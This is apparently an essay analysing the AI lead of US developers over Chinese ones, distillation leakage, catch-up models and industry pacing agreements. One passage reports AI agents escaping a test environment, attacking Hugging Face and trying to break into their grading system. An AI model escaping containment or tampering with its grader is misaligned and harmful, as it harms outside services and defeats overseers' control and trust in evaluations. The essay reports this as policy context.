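In American data from 1981 to 2001, a larger knowledge pool raised a firm's productivity and market value, while a larger rivalry pool lowered its market value. To check that research was the cause, the study also used changes in tax credits, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. The estimated return on research was 21% for the firm that paid for it and 55% for society.

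This method needs firms that share a technology but not customers, or the reverse. Frontier AI developers mostly share both, so their knowledge pool and rivalry pool would rise and fall together, and the method couldn't separate the effects of the two. It also requires many years of published figures on research spending, which most AI developers don't have.

### How far behind the followers are

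For AI, researchers have mostly measured the lag itself. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which researchers can calculate from dated test results alone. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which researchers have to forecast.

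The forward-looking and backward-looking lags can differ a lot when the leader speeds up. If the leader releases a much stronger model, the forward-looking lag grows at once, but the backward-looking lag stays the same because it depends only on when the leader passed the follower's present level.

Epoch AI measures the backward-looking lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale and adjusts for their difficulty. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

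The result for a single model depends heavily on the method, as scaling01's estimates for Kimi K3 show. Moonshot AI announced this open-weight model in July 2026. The other index in the table comes from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, backward-looking, from neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, backward-looking, from trend lines | 2.9 |
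| Epoch index, backward-looking, from neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index, backward-looking, from trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, forward-looking, until Moonshot matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6 |
| Epoch index, forward-looking, until any Chinese developer matches it, from the national trend | 11 |

At the time, the Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to short programming problems and tasks in which a model works as an agent. Kimi K3 was strong at programming, but it scored below a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Epoch index is the better guide to general capability because it doesn't depend on hand-picked weights, but Kimi K3's score on it was still preliminary.

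Government evaluators have published figures close to Epoch's. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight Chinese models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reported. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to an expert quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

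Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March. That percentage can't be compared with a lag in months. If the leader's score rises by 2.7% every six months, the follower is six months behind.

All these lags depend on release dates, but developers often use a model internally before they release it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's author personally estimates that such delays add two months to the American lead, and cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to release their models quickly.

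### The Institute for Progress estimate

To work out how much has leaked from the length of a lag, researchers need to estimate how long the lag would be without leaks. The best-known attempt comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk describes three steps.

IFP first compares computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. IFP then uses the past relationship between computing power and capability to convert this advantage into an expected lead of about 13 months. Finally, it estimates that distillation recovers half of that lead, or 6.5 months. The evidence for this last estimate is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with models trained on the outputs of its R1 model.

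80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A simple rule connects all these numbers. Let R be the leader's advantage in computing power, and suppose that each doubling of R is worth the same number of months. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months and

expected lead = 3.25 × log₂ R.

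Having four times as many chips would reduce the advantage from 16 to 4. That removes two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The 13-month estimate rests on past trends, which may not hold for the newest training methods. The 6.5-month estimate is even less certain. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek had full access to R1's written reasoning, and the largest Qwen model it trained on R1's outputs had 32 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and American developers hide much of their models' reasoning. Epoch AI also thinks distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but its view draws partly on the same R1 experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation of IFP's factor of four.

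The estimate also implies that hiring, published research and shared suppliers contribute nothing, unless Chinese developers have other disadvantages that offset these benefits. If computing power implies a 13-month lag and distillation recovers 6.5 months, the remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch observes. ChinaTalk's author suspects that the total benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months. If so, the lag without leaks must be longer than 13 months or the present lag shorter than 6.5.

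Another IFP publication, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), puts the American advantage in computing power at about 10 times and the present lead at about eight months. It cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months. The lead would then be about 15 months, which is more than the 13 months that ChinaTalk reports for a sixteenfold advantage. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, since the tenfold one is for whole countries and the sixteenfold one is for leading developers. But by the rule above, a tenfold advantage should give a lead of only 10.8 months.

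Saif Khan, a co-author, has also given a lower estimate. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, researchers put the gap at three to six months, and Khan thinks it could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then be shortening the gap by slightly less than three to six months.

### What a simple subtraction gives

One rough way to estimate leakage is to subtract the observed lag from the expected lead and attribute the difference to leaks. The next table illustrates this calculation, which none of the sources publishes, with several plausible inputs. The ratio of 7.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, regardless of who uses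 them.

| Advantage in computing power | Expected lead (months) | Lag used (months) | Left for leaks (months) | Share of expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13.0 | 7 | 6.0 | 46% |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 9, with unreleased models | 4.0 | 31% |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 7 | 3.8 | 35% |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 9, with unreleased models | 1.8 | 17% |
| 7.2 times | 9.3 | 7 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 7.2 times | 9.3 | 9, with unreleased models | 0.3 | 3% |

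Small changes in the inputs reduce the estimate from six months to almost nothing, while other choices raise it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years, which would leave 5 to 17 months attributable to leaks at a seven-month lag. With the sixteenfold advantage and the longest lag Epoch has observed, 14 months, the estimate is minus one month. Leaks can't slow a follower down in this way, so a negative estimate means the calculation omits something.

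The subtraction accounts only for computing power. If Chinese engineers gain two months through their own clever methods, it counts those months as leakage. If poorer training data sets them back two months, the result understates leakage by that amount. Better figures for computing power would narrow the range in the table, but they wouldn't correct this error.

The last column is also not the leakage rate σ from the membership example, in which a safety consortium of any size was stable up to a rate of 0.5. All the shares in the table are below 0.5, but this doesn't show that a consortium would be stable, because σ applies to the benefit of safety effort and the table gives shares of a lead in capability. Distillation can pass on much of a model's skill and little of its safety, so the two rates may differ widely. The leader's commercial loss may also differ from the share of the lead that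 a follower recovers. A follower that recovers half of the lead could take most of the leader's customers if its model is cheap and good enough, or very few if customers insist on the best model.

### Traffic, resemblance and test scores

Other evidence avoids the subtraction by looking for distillation directly. American developers count the exchanges they believe others have harvested, and the total in Anthropic's September report was more than 180 million. These counts show that Chinese developers put real effort into distillation but are a poor measure of what it achieved.

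Exchanges with a model differ in value. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers often use a lot of model output to clean and refine existing data, and get only a few good training examples from that output. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes text from frontier models as an efficient way to start a model off in reasoning, especially in the earlier stages of training, but not as the main driver of Chinese progress.

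The benefit of harvested data also isn't proportional to the amount. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The reported fall in harvested data is 90 to 99%. A 90% fall would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, more than were needed to distil R1, so it could be only a nuisance. A 99% fall would leave 1 billion, which could be a serious loss.

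Resemblance between models is another clue. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. But the internet contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a model could learn to identify itself as Claude without its developer sending Claude a prompt. Two models may also resemble each other because their developers bought the same data.

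A better test could borrow the controls from the patent studies. Researchers would check whether a Chinese model resembles Claude more than a control model does, using a control whose developer has good records showing that it didn't use Claude. They should look at unusual mistakes, because good models give the same correct answers anyway. They could also check whether a new quirk of Claude appeared in the Chinese model only after Anthropic released the version that has it. This would be good evidence of copying, but it wouldn't show how many months the copying saved. mtslive's *America First* proposes a measure of that kind, the proportion of a foreign model that derives from the public capabilities of American ones, and concludes that nobody has it yet.

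The speed of progress on tests can also suggest leakage. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation is one possible reason. Others are that catching up is easier than going first, that developers train for the skills this index rewards, or that the two fastest Chinese companies were lucky. scaling01 doesn't consider the timing a particularly good estimate of when large-scale distillation began.

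### Who publishes the estimates

Many of the people who publish these numbers have a stake in them. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and evasion of chip controls. The industry estimate that Fist and colleagues use may have the same weakness, because American developers are asking the government for help against distillation.

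Chip sellers have the opposite interest. 80,000 Hours quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that China is "just nanoseconds behind the US". If export controls have failed to hold China back, the case for stopping Nvidia from selling there is weaker. Advocates of slower AI development benefit from high estimates of leakage, because these suggest that Chinese progress depends on American progress. The presenter of the 80,000 Hours piece is openly one of these advocates.

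Anthropic is an interested party, but it may still be right, and it has traffic records that nobody else can see. Still, readers can give more weight to estimates whose inputs they can change. Epoch publishes its scores, and scaling01 gives separate results for each index, so a sceptic can recalculate the lag. Readers can't do that with an unexplained figure of seven months from an unnamed industry source.

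### What the events of autumn 2026 could show

A natural experiment could measure what these estimates can't, but it requires an event that suddenly changes the amount of leakage for reasons unrelated to the followers' own progress. The tightening of access in autumn 2026 comes close. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close a loophole, found in August, that let Chinese companies see their models' reasoning.

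If distillation is worth 6.5 months and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should gradually grow from about seven months towards 13, but if distillation is worth one month, the lag should hardly change. The effect will take time to appear, because followers can keep using the data they have already collected and a training run takes about three months, by Epoch AI's rough figure. Chinese models released before early 2027 are therefore weak evidence for either estimate.

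Some early reports already point to a wider gap between American and Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites estimates that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, from three to six. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and some of the added tests put Chinese models further behind. American models had also improved sharply.

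A second shock makes the experiment harder to interpret. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. If Chinese developers lost that third, the American advantage would grow by a factor of 1.5. By the rule used above, this alone would add 1.9 months to the expected lead. A longer lag in 2027 could come from fewer chips, less distillation or both.

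Comparing companies could help to separate the two. ByteDance has banned distillation from outside models, partly to avoid trouble with the White House, according to a report that AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites. Suppose the lag of companies that relied on distillation grows from 7 to 11 months, while ByteDance's grows from 8 to 10. If the chip rule hurts both equally, the effect of the new defences is

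(11 − 7) − (10 − 8) = 2 months.

ByteDance is an imperfect control. Its own ban may still be causing it to fall behind, which would make the estimate too low. It also rents many chips, so the new rule may hurt it more than others.

Comparing skills within each company looks more promising. Hiding a model's reasoning protects mathematics better than code, so the new defences should slow followers more in mathematics than in programming. A shortage of chips, a departing researcher or a delayed release would affect both skills, though perhaps not equally. If the lag in mathematics grows by four months and the lag in programming by one, hiding the reasoning probably caused much of the difference.

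For this to work, evaluators would need unchanging private tests in both subjects and a record of when each model finished training as well as when it was released. American developers could help by publishing monthly estimates of how much data each company still harvests. Without those estimates, nobody could tell whether a small effect meant that distillation had never mattered or that the defences had failed.

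Followers may also find substitutes for a source they lose. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude, and research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. If followers find such substitutes, a lag that barely changed in 2027 would be better evidence of how easily they replace a lost source than of how much they had learned from it. Even a clear result would apply only to distillation, because know-how can still leak when staff change jobs or researchers publish.

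## What outsiders do when the members slow down

Estimates of the lag describe followers chasing leaders that develop as fast as they can. A pacing agreement would slow the leaders, which might change the followers' speed too. Some people who argue about pacing predict that outsiders will overtake members that slow down, while others predict that outsiders will slow down too because they depend on the members' advances.

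### Overtaking or following

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's prediction that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". American politicians tend to accept even less of a slowdown. Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposes slowing down for the same reason. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

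For the second prediction, Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it, and who slows when the boat does. mtslive concludes that pacing American models alone might slow progress everywhere, without a treaty, but calls this speculation. Some Chinese writers describe a similar dependence. FuneralAI, in *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, points out that Chinese models scoring close to Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared only after its release in early June. This is weak evidence of dependence, because developers working independently but a few months behind would release their models in the same order.

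Chinese developers are unlikely to slow down by choice. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A Chinese industry expert told Global Times that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. If outsiders do slow down, it will probably be because they have less to learn from the members.

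### A simple model of catching up

The following model is only an illustration, with round numbers chosen to fit the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI found. It measures capability in months of progress at the members' normal speed.

Members advance at speed v, which is normally 1. An outsider advances at speed h by its own means (h no longer stands for the probability of an alarm). It also learns from the members, and it learns more when it is further behind. Let κ be the share of the gap that it makes up each month in this way. Then

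outsider's speed = h + κ × gap.

The gap stops changing when the outsider moves as fast as the members, which happens at

gap = (v − h)/κ.

Suppose h is 0.5 and κ is 1/14. When the outsider is seven months behind, it makes half a month of progress each month by its own work and another half by learning from the members, so it keeps pace with them. If the members slow to 0.7 months of progress per month, the outsider at first still makes a full month of progress per month. As the gap narrows, the outsider has less to learn from the members, and it slows until it also makes 0.7 months of progress per month.

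| Members' speed (v) | Learning rate (κ) | Gap in the long run, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/14 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | 1/14 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 1/28 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | Any | The outsider overtakes |

In the last row, the members move more slowly than the outsider does on its own. The outsider catches up after 25 months if κ is 1/14 and after 35 months if κ is half that. Closing leaks can therefore delay overtaking but can't prevent it once v is below h.

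After the members slow to 0.7 of their normal pace, the gap shrinks slowly. It is still 4.6 months after one year and 3.6 after two, and it eventually settles at 2.8. The lag in calendar time, which an evaluator would find by comparing release dates, shrinks less. It settles at four months, because the members now need that long to make 2.8 months of normal progress.

Small slowdowns hardly change the gap. Astral Codex Ten lists common proposals for safety rules, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and describes them as relatively light burdens. If such rules slowed members by 2%, the gap would settle at 6.7 months instead of 7.

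### Why the outsider's own speed decides the result

A seven-month lag is compatible with any value of h from 0 to 1 if κ is chosen to match. The next table shows how outsiders' responses would differ across these pairs of h and κ.

| Own speed (h) | Learning rate (κ) | If members slow to 0.7 | If members stop completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/7 | Gap settles at 4.9 months | Never overtakes |
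| 0.25 | 1/9.3 | Gap settles at 4.2 months | Overtakes after 13 months |
| 0.5 | 1/14 | Gap settles at 2.8 months | Overtakes after 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1/35 | Overtakes after 38 months | Overtakes after 8 months |
| 1 | 0 | Overtakes after 23 months | Overtakes after 7 months |

The last row is Amodei's case, in which the outsider learns nothing from the members and catches up once they have given up seven months of progress, however they spread the delay. The first row is the water-skier, an outsider that can't advance unless the members do. In the rows between, the members can give up more than seven months of progress and still stay ahead, as long as they don't slow below the speed the outsider can manage alone. The members can't work out which row they are in from today's lag.

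Estimates based on computing power make a different assumption about how fast outsiders progress without leaks. In the Institute for Progress calculation that ChinaTalk uses, followers relying on their own work would settle 13 months behind the leaders and advance at the same pace, as long as the sixteenfold gap in computing power doesn't change. In the catch-up model with h at 0.5, an outsider without leaks would fall further behind every month.

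The computing-power estimate also implies that the members can slow down for a long time, but not indefinitely. Suppose the members slow to 0.7 of full speed, the outsiders' own work continues at full speed, and leaks still recover half of the remaining distance. The members' underlying advantage of 13 months then shrinks by 0.3 months each month, and the outsiders catch up after 43 months. Someone who looked only at the visible lead of 6.5 months would expect them to catch up after 22 months. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also treats computing power as decisive. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 even though it steals American methods and finished models.

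ChinaTalk similarly argues that the decision whether to slow down should depend on X, the number of months China gains from American advances, rather than on today's seven-month lag. Without American help, the lag would be seven months plus X. The argument seems right, but members also need to know whether an outsider that lost this help would keep advancing at full speed from further back, as the computing-power estimate implies, or at half speed.

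### Limits on inputs and delays in release

In the same analysis, from December 2026, ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways of slowing down. In the first, developers limit what goes into their models, for example by using less computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. In the second, they keep building at full speed but hold finished models back longer for safety tests. The author doesn't count the second as pacing, because capabilities keep growing, but thinks American regulation is moving toward it.

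The author expects limits on inputs to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. Each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, so a large cut in computing power shortens the lead by less than one might expect. By the rule used for the 13-month estimate, members that halved their computing power would reduce their advantage from sixteenfold to eightfold and their expected lead from 13 months to 9.75. If outsiders could still recover half the lead through distillation, the visible lead would fall from 6.5 months to 4.9.

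This holds for a single cut, after which both sides grow at the same rate again. A freeze would set members back much more. If they stopped adding computing power while outsiders doubled theirs every year, a sixteenfold advantage would disappear in four years. Restricting automated research could also set members back more than the rule implies, because Epoch AI expects frontier developers to be able to run more of the best models on their own research and widen their lead, even if the ratio of computing power doesn't change.

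A delay in release works differently, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models puts Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American developers hold back their models for six extra months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap between them may hardly change. The author thinks it might even widen.

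In the catch-up model with h at 0.5, the members' true lead over the outsider widens when they delay releases. Suppose members who used to release each model at once start holding it for six months. During the first six months, the outsider studies older models and comes within 2.1 months of the best public one. But the members keep developing models in private, and their true lead grows from 7 months to 8.1. In the long run, the outsider is again 7 months behind the public models and 13 months behind the private ones. If the outsider learned nothing from the members (h = 1), the true lead would stay at 7 months throughout.

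Members would lose sales by delaying releases, because customers compare the models they can buy. Outsiders would come closest to the public frontier just when members had nothing new to offer. A ChinaTalk article expects American developers to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers.

Delaying releases and limiting inputs also reduce different dangers. A delay gives hospitals or software companies time to prepare before a hacking ability spreads, including through copies. But it doesn't slow the development of models inside the companies, and those models could escape control before they are released. Delays also let a member race in secret, as in the two-firm model of racing and pacing. Members can combine the two methods, limiting inputs to slow the dangerous work and delaying releases to keep some of the lead they would otherwise lose because of those limits.

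However, holding models back blocks only some leaks. It would do little to stop know-how from spreading through hiring, published research or resold training data. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation" for everything followers gain from being behind, a reference to cyclists who save energy by riding in a leader's slipstream.

### How fast outsiders could go alone

Chips are the best reason to think that h is low. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, mostly through renting, but also through legal purchases and smuggling. Progress that seems to be an outsider's own may therefore also depend on the members' country. According to an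 expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House said that Moonshot had used banned American chips in Thailand, as well as distilled data, to train Kimi K3.

The US government can therefore reduce h as well as κ, which a consortium of developers can't do by itself. There are early signs of an effect. Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, so the shortage may not last.

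China's other supposed advantages would do little to raise h during a slowdown of a year or two. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power plants can't replace missing chips and memory. Researchers also aren't returning to China in large numbers. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

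The case for a higher h comes from people who train models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, by an author at the American developer Zyphra, argues that cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models would not slow them much, because they do their own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed early on that it could train a reasoning model without borrowed examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay local experts to write out solutions, as American developers do. The author thinks they use other models mainly because it is cheaper.

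This is a good argument that Chinese developers could continue without distillation, but a weaker one that they could do so at the same speed, because more expensive data and less efficient training would use up scarce money and chips. It also leaves out the benefit of knowing what to try. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars today if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Before the launch, the company had considered projects such as nuclear fusion and air taxis.

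Past leaks may also have raised h permanently. CNAS (2026) warns that each generation of distilled models locks in gains just as AI begins to speed up AI research. MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If an outsider's model can do useful research, the outsider keeps that advantage even if it never sees another American model. Outsiders can also learn from one another. FuneralAI describes open-weight releases as uniting every team outside the closed laboratories, and those releases would continue if the members paused.

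The model's weakest assumption is that h stays the same when the members slow down. Copying is attractive while a leader regularly produces something better. As the gap closes, an outsider has more reason to move engineers and chips to original research, and the chance to lead the industry could attract investors. In the example, a rise in h from 0.5 to 0.7 would close the gap completely when members move at 0.7, and anything higher would put the outsider ahead. Epoch AI argues that an outsider can overtake only through its own innovations, and doubts that companies with a tenth of the computing power will innovate faster than the leaders. During a slowdown, though, those companies would only have to beat the leaders' reduced speed.

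Outsiders could also get ahead in part of the market without overtaking the members in general capability. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* points out that some customers need a capable model that they can run on their own equipment without the developer's permission. Chinese developers already lead among those customers. If members held back new models, other customers would have a reason to switch too, even if the members still led on every test.

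### Closing the leaks during a slowdown

When members agree to slow down, leaks reduce the lead they can give up and pass some of the slowdown on to outsiders. The table compares both effects after one year, assuming h is 0.5 and the starting gap is seven months. All figures are in months of normal progress.

| Leaks | Lead if members race | Lead if members slow to 0.7 | Outsider's progress if members race | Outsider's progress if members slow |
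|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (κ = 1/14) | 7.0 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Halved (κ = 1/28) | 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| None (κ = 0) | 13.0 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

By slowing down, the members lose 3.6 months of progress in the year. If leaks don't change, the outsider loses 1.2 months, a third as much. Halving the leaks would slow the outsider twice as much as the members' slowdown does, even if the members kept racing. Leaks make an outsider's progress depend on the members' pace, but as long as h doesn't change, an outsider is always slower without leaks.

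Which effect matters more for stability depends mainly on h and on how long the slowdown lasts. If h is well below the members' new speed and the slowdown lasts for years, the outsider eventually slows to their speed, and restraint achieves its purpose outside the consortium too. If the slowdown lasts only a few months, the outsider has barely begun to slow, and the members mostly just lose ground. They also mostly just lose ground in a slowdown of any length if h is close to or above v. Their loss then grows, and with it the temptation to leave or cheat.

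Closing the leaks makes the members' lead safer, but it also means they lose more of that lead by slowing down. In the table, a year of restraint shortens the lead by 2.4 months with the present leaks, 2.9 with half of them and 3.6 with none. Members that mainly want to avoid being overtaken should find it easier to slow down with a lead of 6.5 months than with one of 4.6, but those that value every additional month equally would be more tempted to race if the leaks were closed.

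Outsiders may respond to closed leaks by doing more of their own research, as ByteDance did when it banned distillation. Hindustan Times warns that American developers may come to regret closing the leaks, because a China that copies is easier to stay ahead of than one that reaches the frontier through its own research. In the model, if members slow to 0.7 and halve the leak rate κ, but the outsider's own research pace h rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the gap settles at 2.8 months. That is the same gap as if κ had not been halved and h had stayed at 0.5. If h rises above 0.7, the outsider overtakes the members.

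This is a reason to watch how outsiders respond, but a weak reason to leave the leaks open. Outsiders need time to build independent research, while losing fresh data starts to hurt them at their next training run, and a shortage of chips limits how far h can rise. Members planning a slowdown of a year or two would therefore probably gain by closing leaks first. For a much longer slowdown, they would also need some influence over h, through chip controls or an agreement with the outsiders.

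Members won't use a larger lead to slow down unless they decide beforehand how much of it they are willing to give up. Some people in Washington wanted a bigger lead before slowing down. When Qian asked them how big it should be, none had a clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Members could guard against this by agreeing on a lead at which they will start to slow down and a smaller one at which they may speed up again, and by having an outside evaluator measure the lead.

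## What AI developers have agreed since 2023 and how antitrust law limits it

Since 2023, AI developers have mostly agreed to exchange information and test models. No published agreement between them specifies how much of a lead they would give up or sets any other common limit on how fast they develop AI. Developers that slowed down did so alone, partly because a joint promise to slow down could break American antitrust law.

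### Sharing threat information and test results

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter calling on all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to the fact that no company could trust the others to follow.

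In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's public description of its March 2025 information-sharing agreement mentions no deadline for reporting, no penalty for failing to report and no limit on the models a member may build or sell. A member can therefore comply with the agreement while developing models as fast as it likes. That probably makes the agreement easy to sustain, because a member that stopped sharing would save only some staff time and could stop receiving other members' warnings.

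In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, all of which were already available to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, takes this as a sign that antitrust concerns may hold back joint work on unreleased systems. Testing a model after its release can reveal faults, but too late to stop the launch. The binding deal that the two companies were negotiating in September 2026 would be more useful if it covered unreleased models, but each company would then learn what its competitor was about to sell.

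By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. Suppose a distiller targets all three companies, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing. Each company would miss half of such campaigns on its own, but only one in eight if all three shared their findings. Sharing evidence doesn't oblige any company to close an account, however, and the companies were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another.

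### Public statements about pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but it does not commit any company to anything. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown, and Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the tools in case one became necessary.

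An accident at OpenAI that month made the subject more urgent. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from their closed test environment during a hacking test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and they also tried to break into the system grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down: this incident and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that Amodei wanted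 the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for talks between companies.

Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would only delay releases.

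Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

The White House accord of 29 September calls for outside audits but names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

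Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, came closer to proposing a limit on speed. He wants American law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety research. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this difference, since a company can accept a longer wait if its competitors have to wait too.

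Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days for each would total 12 to 18 months. These totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

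### Pauses by single companies

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next-generation Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI has since resumed work on Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was its strongest public model in early December.

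Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

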